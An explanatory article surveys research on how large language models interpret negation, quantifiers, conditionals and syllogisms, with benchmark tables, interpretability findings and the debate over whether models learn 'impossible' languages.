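# Negation, quantifiers and conditionals in large language models, and the impossible-language debate

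## Negation, quantifiers, conditionals and the idea of an impossible language

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether the models interpret and reason with "not", "every", "some", "few" and "if" as people do. They have also argued about impossible languages, meaning those that, according to a given theory, no child could acquire as a native language. Both lines of work bear on what a system that produces good English knows, and how closely that matches what an English speaker knows.

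### The logical words

Words like "every" and "not" don't name objects and carry very little content, but they determine what follows from a sentence. From "Every dax is a wug" and "No wug is blue", a reader can conclude that no dax is blue without knowing what a dax is. Logicians call this property topic neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) explains informally that the truth of such a statement does not depend on which individuals it is about.

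That makes the words good test material, because a researcher can work out the right answer in advance. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) write that formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that describes meaning with logic, has had real successes with quantifiers and conditionals, but that ordinary content words proved harder to formalise. There is also reason to expect a system that learns from text to have trouble with these words. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain that a learner can work out that "difficult" means something like "hard" because the two appear near similar words. But "some" and "every" also appear near similar words, even though they affect the meaning of a sentence very differently.

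The rule for "not" is the simplest. "Not p" is true when p is false, and false when p is true. "If" joins two sentences, so its table needs four rows:

| p | q | not p | if p, then q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

This reading of "if" is the material conditional, which amounts to "not p, or q". It was part of the logic that Gottlob Frege published in 1879, and it is still the reading students learn first. The bottom two rows look strange, since they make "If Paris is in Spain, then snow is green" true simply because Paris is not in Spain.

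The argument for those rows relies on the meaning of "every". If "Every guest has a badge" is true of a room, then "If this person is a guest, this person has a badge" should be true of each person in it. The room may contain a guest with a badge, a waiter with a badge and a cleaner without one, and these three people correspond to the three "true" rows. A guest without a badge would make the general claim false, and corresponds to the "false" row.

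Not everyone accepts that the truth table gives the meaning of the English word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* compares "if" with "because". Knowing that she left and that he arrived does not tell anyone whether she left because he arrived, and the truth of an "if" sentence may likewise depend on more than the truth of its parts. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the supposed faults come from misapplying the material conditional, which is properly used to mark what follows given a background theory. The dispute matters for testing because, if English "if" does not follow the table, a test that uses the table as its answer key will mark some sensible answers wrong.

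Quantifiers are words such as "every", "some", "most" and "few". Each states a relation between two sets. Let A be the students in a class and B the people who passed the exam:

- "All A are B" is true when every member of A is also in B (A ⊆ B).
- "Some A are B" is true when the sets share at least one member (A ∩ B ≠ ∅).
- "No A are B" is true when they share none (A ∩ B = ∅).
- "Most A are B" is true when more members of A are in B than outside it (|A ∩ B| > |A − B|).

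If six of ten students passed, "some students passed" is true, and so is "most students passed", because six is more than four. The sentence is false with "all" or "no". Only how many passed and how many failed matters, not which students they were. "Few" also depends on number, but it has no fixed threshold. Three out of ten may be few for passes but not for left-handers.

What counts as correct reasoning with "all" depends on the choice of logic. On the modern rule, "All the students passed" is true if there are no students, since no student failed. Aristotle took "All A are B" to imply that there is at least one A, so he accepted the step from "All A are B" and "All B are C" to "Some A are C". Modern logic rejects that step. Researchers who test models on syllogisms therefore have to specify which rule they are using.

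### What ordinary interpretation adds

"Some of the students passed" is true even when all of them passed, because the set of students and the set of people who passed overlap. But a student who hears the teacher say it will conclude that somebody failed, since the teacher has seen the results and would have said "all" if everyone had passed. Linguists call an inference like this, which goes beyond the literal meaning, an implicature. A speaker can take it back without contradiction ("Some of them passed; in fact, they all did"), which is a good reason to think that "not all" is not part of the meaning of "some".

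Hearers make a similar addition to "if". Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten pounds" will assume that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn. The truth table doesn't support that assumption, because the sentence is still true if the lawn goes unmown and the ten pounds are paid anyway. The hearer has understood "if" as "if and only if", which is known as conditional perfection. Whether this happens depends on the content, since nobody takes "If it's a spaniel, it's a dog" to mean that only spaniels are dogs.

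This makes human mistakes hard to identify. Suppose a person learns that the neighbour got the ten pounds and concludes that he mowed the lawn. The inference is a fallacy according to the truth table, but it is valid if the person took "if" to also mean "only if".

### Correct answers and human answers

A test of a model can therefore measure whether it gives the logically correct answer or whether it answers as people do, including the meanings they add and the mistakes they make. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model is told that all ten students passed and is asked whether "Some of the students passed" is true. "Yes" is logically correct, but a person who takes "some" to imply "not all" would answer "no". Researchers can check logical correctness with an answer key, but to measure likeness to people they need a human baseline, meaning people's answers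 to the same items.

Futrell and Mahowald give an example of why the baseline matters. The critics Murphy and colleagues asked leading models to pretend that "glart" means both a group of alien creatures and the act of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, were not sure how to answer, and they expect the question would confuse many people. When they tried it on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer the critics had wanted. A correct answer is evidence of skill at grammatical analysis, but not that the model resembles ordinary speakers, who would probably be stuck.

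Language models of late 2026 write mathematical proofs that pass a proof checker, a program that mechanically verifies every step. Such proofs are full of "not", "every" and "if", and the checker rejects the whole proof if one inference is wrong. So when a model in some experiment gets a negated question or a conditional wrong, a general inability of language models to do logic cannot be the explanation. The cause must be that model's age or size, the wording of the item, or the model interpreting an everyday sentence differently from the way people do.

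### How a language model learns, and how to measure it

A network's parameters start with random values, and its output is nonsense. A training program then feeds it passages of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. After billions of these adjustments the network produces fluent text, without anyone having specified what "not" means.

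Jurafsky and Martin call this stage pretraining, and they describe three more. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and finally on multi-step problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics and logic. The last stage rewards correct answers, but nothing in it rewards a model for interpreting "some" as "not all", as people often do. It could therefore plausibly make a model's answers less like people's while improving its logic. Experiments on impossible languages mostly use models that have only been pretrained, whereas tests of current chatbots use models that have been through all four stages.

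Two measurements of a model's predictions recur in this field. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model that has read "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, so their surprisals are about 1.2 and 3.6 bits. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals, as in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026). *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) sets out the proposal of Hale in 2001 and Levy in 2008 that a word's difficulty for a reader is proportional to its surprisal, so people should slow down at less predictable words.

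The perplexity of a text is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal per word, measured in bits. If a model gives the three words of "Nobody has arrived" probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, their surprisals are 3, 1 and 2 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an experimenter who trains one copy of a model on English and another on scrambled English can compare how fast the two scores fall. Because perplexity averages over every word, a model can score well while missing a rule that affects one word in twenty. Surprisal at the affected words is a more sensitive test of that rule.

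### The 2023 claim and what "impossible" means

On 8 March 2023 the New York Times published *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and by Jeffrey Watumull, a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. They wrote that humans have a universal grammar, an innate endowment that limits which languages humans can learn, whereas programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility".

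One criticism of language models is that they learn too much. Some quite simple grammatical rules appear in no known language, which would need explaining if children could learn any rule equally well. Chomsky's explanation is that children's innate equipment excludes such rules. If he is right, a learner that excludes nothing is a poor guide to how children learn.

For example, the negative sentences "The dog did not bark" and "My sister did not call" fit two different rules. One puts "not" after the auxiliary verb "did", however long the subject is. The other puts "not" after the third word. With a longer subject, the first rule gives "The old dog next door did not bark", while the second gives "The old dog not next door did bark". A child who has heard only the short sentences has equal evidence for both rules. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of them is the learner's inductive bias.

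Chomsky treats the bias as a hard limit that rules out the counting rule. Futrell and Mahowald describe the biases of neural networks as soft constraints, under which a network can learn the counting rule but may need more evidence. A bias may also be specific to language or apply to learning in general, like people's preference for simple patterns in many domains.

Chomsky and colleagues offered no experiment to support their claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) found that those who made the claim had cited a single experimental paper, from 2020, on an older type of network. When they tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the results went against the claim. However, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that larger models, given further training on altered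 English, nearly close the gap between possible languages and some impossible ones.

Much of the debate depends on the meaning of "impossible", which people use in several senses. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) separate languages that break a universal from languages that only break a strong tendency. They note that no known language has a rule that requires counting past two positions, so a language with the third-word rule for "not" is impossible. The great majority of languages that put the verb before its object also put words like "in" before the noun. A version of English with "the house in" for "in the house" would be implausible because it breaks this tendency, but a child might learn it without much trouble.

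"Unattested" is weaker still, meaning only that no known people speaks the language, perhaps because of historical accident. *Anything Goes?* (2025) treats its unattested languages as possible, including some with noun phrases in the order "red three these houses".

Researchers use "impossible language" in different senses. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes a 1993 experiment in which researchers taught an invented language with "impossible" elements to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. An element counted as impossible if it broke a principle of the grammatical theory of the day or if no known language had it. These are very different standards, since a theory can change while the languages stay the same. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) use the term only for languages that violate innate biases specific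 to language. This definition is the closest to what Chomsky meant, but applying it requires knowing what those biases are.

Kallini and colleagues arrange their languages on a continuum, from random shuffles of English words to rules based on counting, because linguists have not agreed on a boundary between possible and impossible languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that this ranking is arbitrary, since one structure that no language has cannot be more unattested than another. The objection is right about "unattested", since a structure either occurs in some language or does not. It is weaker if "impossible" means "extremely hard to learn", because difficulty comes in degrees and training experiments measure it.

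## Tests of how models answer negated questions

"Not" has the simplest rule of the logical words, but answering a question that contains it takes some work. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a person or a model has to avoid "Madrid" and find an answer that fits, such as another city. Researchers have given language models tasks like this since 2019, and the models have often failed. Whether those failures show a poor grasp of "not" depends partly on how natural the questions are and on whether the models could reason before answering.

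### The early tests

The first tests used BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, compared the probabilities BERT gave to pairs of words such as "bird" and "tree" in sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". In every item, BERT favoured the word that made the sentence without "not" true, even when "not" was present, so it rated "A robin is not a bird" above "A robin is not a tree". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar pattern across thousands of facts. For example, BERT's top prediction was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___".

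Ettinger also tested a few sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The larger version of BERT favoured the true word in all of these negative sentences and in 75% of the affirmative ones. She suspected that such sentences were more common in the training text.

Kassner and Schütze also suspected that negated sentences were too rare for BERT to learn from. They trained a new BERT model to predict words in an artificial text with as many negative sentences as positive ones, in which anything "good" was also "not bad". The model memorised the sentences it had seen but mostly failed to complete the ones they had held back. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every test sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn "not" from labelled examples, although it had not learned it from predicting words,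 even when negation was common.

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 and related models on six negation benchmarks. The larger models were no more sensitive to negation than the smaller ones, and sometimes less sensitive, according to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). Only training the models to follow instructions helped. Today's chatbots have all had that training, and many can also write out their reasoning before they answer.

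### The same question with and without "not"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem persists in recent models. They took questions from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts about the world, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning from supplied information, and GQA and PTR contain questions about pictures. They used a program to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, so "What is the capital of India?" became, for example, "What is not the capital of India?"

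This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, checked that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous, and that it negated the whole of the original question. Yoon and colleagues kept the 105,048 pairs that passed. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which adds a claim about time. For example, a city that is not the capital now may have been the capital in the past.

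They put the two versions of each question to the model separately and scored the answers in three steps:

1. Accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answered correctly.
2. Answer change is the share of those correct cases in which the model gave a different answer once the question was negated.
3. Category preservation is the share of the changed answers that were the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals.

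The repetition rate is 100% minus the answer change rate. These are the averages over the benchmarks:

| Model | Original question right | Same answer repeated under negation | Changed answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
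| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |

When GPT-5.6 Luna answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question about half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. When the models did change their answer, they nearly always switched to a sensible one.

Larger Gemma models repeated themselves less than smaller ones, unlike the models that Truong and colleagues tested. But Gemma 3-27B, a small open model, did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5, which is much stronger at most tasks, so the score may not measure general ability to handle logic.

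Yoon and colleagues found that, averaged over the six open models, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer if it had given that answer a higher probability, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. One might expect the opposite, since someone who is sure that the capital is Madrid should find it easy to avoid saying Madrid. Each model also tended to give one particular answer to many negated questions of the same type, and it was especially likely to repeat its original answer if that was the one.

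### What happens inside the model

To see why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. These models represent each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, and each layer in a stack updates these lists. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons transform the list for one token at a time. The model predicts the next word from the final token's list, so any effect of "not" on the answer must reach that list.

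Researchers have used activation patching to trace how "not" affects a model's answer. They run the model on "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" and save its internal values, called activations, from both runs. They then rerun one of the prompts, replacing the activations in one part of the model with those from the other run. If the model's preference shifts from one answer towards the other, that part carries some of the effect of "not". If nothing changes, that part probably doesn't matter much. Repeating this for many parts shows roughly where the information goes.

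In Gemma 3-12B, "not" affected the answer mostly indirectly. Its effect first reached the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, then passed from these and other words to the final token in layers 22 to 25. The direct path from "not" to the final token moved the model's preference only 1.3% of the way between the two answers, compared with 21.9% for the path from the answer-type words.

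Once negation affected the final token, its effect looked similar whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues averaged the change that negation made to the final token's internal values and called the result the negation signal. Subtracting this average while the model processed a negated prompt brought back the answer to the original question in up to 48.6% of the cases where Gemma 3-12B had avoided it. The subtraction had a much weaker effect in Qwen3.5-9B, so the idea of a single signal fits some models better than others.

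The signal then had three effects in the later layers:

- Some attention heads that normally fetch the original answer paid less attention to the word that leads to it ("Spain"). In successful cases, one such head reduced the share of its attention on these words from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads paid more attention to the words for the answer type. This raised the scores of cities in general without favouring any one city.
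- Certain neurons raised the score of a particular city, such as Paris. They tended to favour similar candidates whatever the original answer was.

This explains how a model that can produce a sensible alternative may still fail. The model lowers the score of "Madrid" and raises the score of a default city, which is usually enough. But nothing in the process reliably checks that the default differs from the answer the question rules out. If "Madrid" starts with a high enough score, or is itself the default, the model answers "Madrid".

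Yoon and colleagues tested this on cases where Gemma 3-12B had repeated its original answer. The usual changes were present but smaller. When they doubled the changes in 256 of the relevant neurons, the model stopped giving the original answer in about 41% of these cases. But they could not fully explain the role of confidence, because in none of the four models did the heads they had identified support the original answer more strongly in the failures than in the successes.

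*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of the failures. The study used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and compared the models' scores for a correct word like "mammal" and an incorrect one like "frog". Six open models scored the correct word higher in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" shifted the scores toward the correct word in at least 95% of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention heads in the later layers, which promoted words that often occur near "amphibian". Disabling the attention in those layers raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%.

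On their account, the models mainly build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid", and a separate shortcut then interferes. Yoon and colleagues attribute the weakness to the correction itself. Both groups studied Llama 3.1-8B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The questions may explain part of it. "Not gas" leaves a few natural alternatives that a model could learn as a unit, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost everything as a possible answer.

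### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak for confident answers, training should make it stronger for exactly those answers. Yoon and colleagues designed a method, which they call Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, to do this. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method takes the change in logits that negation already causes and multiplies it by a factor β:

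target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

With β = 1, the target matches what the model already does. The method chooses the smallest β that puts some other word ahead of the original answer by a margin equal to the original answer's lead over the second-ranked word before the negation.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 for the original question, a lead of 4 points. Negating the question lowers "Madrid" to 8 and raises "Paris" to 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". This narrows the gap by 3 points, and each further unit of β narrows it by another 3. Reversing the original lead, so that "Paris" is 4 points ahead, takes β = 8/3. A more confident original answer would need a larger β. The model is then trained to match the target scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

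Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B this way on PopQA alone. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new PopQA questions and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five benchmarks. More than 97% of the changed answers were still of the right kind, and the average score on four standard tests of general ability fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Training the model directly on alternative answers changed about as many answers, but the model then gave the same few replies to nearly every question. Training it to prefer an alternative over the original answer made it change every PopQA answer, but fewer than half of the new answers were of the right type. When the original answer was also the model's most likely answer, the new method raised the change rate only from 34.2% to 40.2%. The method strengthens the model's tendency to avoid the original answer but doesn't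 teach it to check which answer the question excludes.

### How people process "not"

Yoon and colleagues contrast this with how people process negation. They read the psychological research as showing that people first think of the content without "not" and then use it to work out what to rule out. Someone who hears "not the capital of Spain" would think of Madrid and rule it out, so knowing the capital well would help.

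The evidence for this contrast is indirect. Ettinger took her robin sentences from a 1983 study by Fischler and colleagues, which measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is stronger when a word is unexpected. She reports that the N400 indicated that participants expected "bird" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", even though "bird" makes the second sentence false. BERT also favoured "bird" in both sentences. The participants presumably knew that a robin is a bird, so the N400 reflects an early expectation and not their considered judgement. But that early expectation is also the closest human counterpart to a model's next-word prediction, and on that measure people and BERT looked alike.

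Later work complicates the idea that people process negation in two separate steps. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, which compared natural and unnatural negative sentences, as evidence that context can affect how people process a negation while they are still working out the sentence's meaning. In 2004, Mayo and colleagues proposed that success with a negation may depend on the mental schema a person uses to store it. In their example, a listener can store "I am not guilty" as "I am innocent". "Not Madrid" has no such ready opposite, so findings about guilt and innocence may not carry over to capital cities.

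None of this work shows how people would answer the benchmark's questions. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, three of the authors checked a sample of the questions and a sample of one model's answers, but no human participants took the test. The claim that models process negation differently from people is therefore based on comparing models answering questions with people reading sentences.

### Are the questions a fair test?

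"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, because nearly anything is a correct answer and it is hard to see why anyone would want one. A person might suspect a typing error, ask what the questioner meant, or read too quickly and say "Madrid", and nobody knows how often people would do each of these. Yoon and colleagues deliberately allowed such questions, instructing the model that checked the items not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation. This is sensible for testing whether a model applies the rule for "not", which doesn't depend on what people usually say, but it makes the test a poor measure of whether models respond as people do.

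A model trained on a lot of text containing slips and typing errors could also learn to answer the question people usually mean. It would then answer "Madrid", just as it would if it gave "not" too little weight. The internal measurements don't clearly separate these explanations, since a learned habit of discounting an implausible "not" might also show up as a weak correction.

A human baseline would also vary with the testing conditions. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports a rerun of an earlier comparison in which people had seemed to understand short, tricky English statements better than models did. When people could not reread the statements, their accuracy fell to 73%, below GPT-4's 81%. Someone skimming a list of quiz questions might miss the "not" in a question about Spain, but would probably notice it given plenty of time.

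Time to think may matter for models too. Yoon and colleagues don't state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason at length before answering. They explain the mechanism in terms of the prediction at the end of the prompt, so their account describes an immediate answer. A model that first writes "The capital is Madrid, so any other city will do" has the excluded answer in its context when it chooses, which is close to the method they attribute to people.

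### Tests that point the other way

Claude Sonnet 5 also took a test of negation in which it made no mistakes at all. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules and told them which precise interpretation of "not" to use. Suppose a rulebook says that the alarm is on if the override is not on, and that the override is on if the alarm is not on, and gives no other information. Two outcomes are consistent with these rules: only the alarm is on, or only the override is. Whether the alarm is on then depends on the interpretation of "not":

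- Under the credulous reading the answer is yes, because the alarm is on in at least one consistent outcome.
- Under the skeptical reading the answer is no, because it isn't on in all of them.
- Under the well-founded reading the answer is undetermined.
- Under a fourth reading, which counts a statement as false once every attempt to prove it has failed, a program working through the rules never reaches an answer, because each rule sends it back to the other.

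Bao and colleagues generated 120 such rule sets, most of them containing loops like this one, and used logic software to find the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right under all four readings. An older OpenAI reasoning model, o4-mini, was nearly perfect except on the well-founded reading, where it scored 81%. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. Their answers changed in more than half of the cases when the same rules were reordered.

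The rule sets were artificial and all of one size, so the test doesn't cover everything that "not" does in English. But the strongest models applied unfamiliar definitions of "not" through long chains of rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can't handle negation. Other studies of strong models have had similar results. For example, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested default reasoning about generalisations such as "Birds fly", reports that models scoring above 90% overall mostly handled negation well. The failures that Yoon and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 5 must therefore have more to do with the kind of question, or with answering it quickly, than with lacking the concept of negation.

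Some failures in other tests may not be caused by the word "not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) describes an audit in which open models disagreed 80% of the time with statements of the form "They should not rob the store". The same models agreed with the versions without "not" only 29% of the time, so they seem to have mostly rejected both. A model that ignored "not" would do this, but so would a model that tended to disagree with any statement. Telling the two apart requires a measure designed for the purpose, such as the one introduced in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which separates models that don't respond to the negation from models that tend to agree with either version.

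Wording can also change what a negated question means in ordinary conversation. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "must", switching off step-by-step reasoning where they could. One item states that Savir must be at the party and then asks, "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The right answer is "no". Replacing "incorrect" with "not correct" doesn't change the logic, but average accuracy on such questions fell from 52.3% to 33.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

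Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so 17.5% means that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually gave the opposite of the expected answer. With "not correct" it said "yes" 84.5% of the time. Hasan and colleagues point out that such questions can sound rhetorical. In English, "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" usually invites the listener to agree, and many people would say "yes", meaning that it is correct. If the model took the question that way, its answer was scored as wrong even though it fit ordinary English usage.

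Rhetorical readings can't explain every result. "Is it not probable that he'll be there?" can sound just as rhetorical, yet accuracy on that wording was still 56.5%, about the same as for questions with "false" or "incorrect". Hasan and colleagues scored the models only against logic, so someone would have to ask people the same questions to find out which of the models' "wrong" answers match what English speakers would say.

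## Tests of quantifier meaning and syllogisms

Psychologists have studied how people reason with "all", "some" and "no" since the early twentieth century, so researchers who test models on these words can often compare the models' answers with people's.

### Monotonicity

If "Every dog barks" is true, it stays true when "dog" is replaced with a narrower term or "barks" with a broader one. It follows that every poodle barks, but not that every animal does. It also follows that every dog makes a noise, but not that every dog barks at night.

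*Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) gives the general definition. A position is upward monotone if the sentence stays true when a more general term replaces the original, and downward monotone if it stays true when a more specific term does. The pattern depends on the quantifier:

| Quantifier | First position ("dog") | Second position ("barks") |
|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward |
| some | upward | upward |
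| no | downward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |

If few dogs bark, few dogs bark loudly, so "few" is downward monotone in the second position. "Exactly three" is neither upward nor downward monotone in either position. Barwise and Cooper proposed in 1981 that the quantifier words of natural languages are all monotone. Researchers later tested this idea by teaching invented quantifiers to people and neural networks.

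Some arguments take a single monotonicity step. "Every poodle is a dog" and "Every dog barks" give "Every poodle barks", because "barks" is broader than "dog" and a broader term can replace a narrower one in the second position of "every". Arguments of this shape are syllogisms, and people find some of them very hard.

### People and PaLM 2 on the same syllogisms

A syllogism has two premises that share a term, and its conclusion connects the other two terms. Each premise uses "all", "no", "some" or "some are not", and the terms can appear in four orders, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pairs of premises. Of these, 27 have a valid conclusion, and for the other 37 the right answer is "nothing follows".

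*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with 139 people who had answered all 64 syllogisms in an earlier online experiment. Both the people and the models chose from eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". The syllogisms used terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that knowledge of the world wouldn't help. The models had only been pretrained, and the prompt told them to think step by step.

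On the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time. The two largest models did better, and the second largest scored highest, at about 75%, slightly ahead of the largest. On the other 37, which have no valid conclusion, the models scored close to zero because they almost never answered "nothing follows". People are also reluctant to give that answer, but much less so. A model that scored 75% on the first group and zero on the second would be right on only about a third of all 64.

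Of the 27 syllogisms, the ones that PaLM 2 struggled with were all difficult for people too, but the larger models solved some that most people get wrong. For example, "Some bakers are artists" and "No bakers are chemists" together imply that some artists are not chemists. Human accuracy on this form was barely above chance, and two of the PaLM 2 models did much better.

When the premises go from A to B and then from B to C, people tend to state a conclusion that goes from A to C, even when the reverse order is equally valid. All four models also did this, somewhat more than people did.

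People usually disagree about which wrong answer to give to a hard syllogism. On a few syllogisms, though, nearly everyone makes the same mistake:

- No artists are bakers.
- All bakers are chemists.

The premises "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" support the conclusion that some chemists are not artists, because the bakers are chemists but not artists. Only 3% of the human answers gave this conclusion. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow. In a town with only two people, Ann, an artist and a chemist, and Bob, a baker and a chemist, both premises are true, but Ann makes that conclusion false.

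The second term of a "no" statement can be replaced with a narrower one, so "No artists are bakers" implies "No artists are pastry bakers". The popular answer violates this monotonicity rule by replacing "bakers" with the broader "chemists". That replacement would be valid if the first premise were "All artists are bakers", which may be why the wrong answer feels natural.

PaLM 2 did badly on this syllogism at every size, and larger models were less accurate. The three strongest human fallacies also stood out in the models' answers for their high confidence and low accuracy. Eisape and colleagues found that the larger models' overall pattern of fallacies matched people's more closely.

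When Eisape and colleagues repeated the test on Meta's Llama 2 models, the models were about as accurate as people overall. But they failed on some syllogisms that people find easy, such as the one with the premises "Some artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists".

### Which logic do newer models follow?

The PaLM 2 results are several model generations old. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 newer models 160 syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed. Some models judged validity perfectly, and the strongest were hardly influenced by whether a conclusion was believable. Poddar and colleagues did not test people, but they point out that people are far from perfect at this task, and they question whether making models excellent at logic brings them closer to human reasoning.

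Which answers count as correct also depends on how "all" is read. In the artists and bakers problem, "Some chemists are not artists" follows only if there is at least one baker. Aristotle's reading of "all", which Eisape and colleagues used, guarantees this. The modern reading does not, so under it the correct answer would be "nothing follows".

*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge syllogisms by traditional or modern logic. Traditional logic accepts 24 forms of syllogism as valid. Modern logic accepts only 15, because the other nine assume that something exists. Zang and colleagues wrote 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese covering all 24 forms, half about things that exist and half about things that don't, such as unicorns. A model that accepts all 24 forms scores 100% against the traditional key and 62.5% (15 out of 24) against the modern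 key. A model that accepts only the 15 scores 62.5% against the traditional key and 100% against the modern key.

These are some of the results for English syllogisms about things that exist:

| Model | Agreement with traditional logic | Agreement with modern logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 99.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 96.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 69.6% |
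| Qwen3-8B with thinking | 64.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100.0% |

In what developers call "thinking" mode, a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Turning this mode on changed Qwen3-8B's answers from mostly traditional to almost entirely modern. GPT-5 followed the modern rule on every item in both languages.

The traditional scores in the table are less informative than the modern ones. Every syllogism in the test was valid in traditional logic, so a model that accepted every conclusion would score 100%. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, got that score, probably without being good at traditional logic. To do well on the modern scoring, a model has to accept some forms and reject others.

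Not all of the strong models were consistent. On English syllogisms, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with modern logic 99% of the time when the things described existed but only 64% of the time when they didn't. This is backwards, since the modern rule matters most for empty classes like unicorns.

No people took this test. In ordinary conversation, someone who says that all her children are at university would mislead listeners if she had no children, so people probably assume much of the time that the group being described has members. If so, GPT-5's perfect score comes from a stricter logic than people use. But a person might also reject "Some dogs are mammals" as a conclusion from "All dogs are mammals" for an unrelated reason, which is that "some" suggests "not all". Only testing people on the same items could show how often they agree with GPT-5 and whether they do so for the same reason.

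### Scope ambiguity
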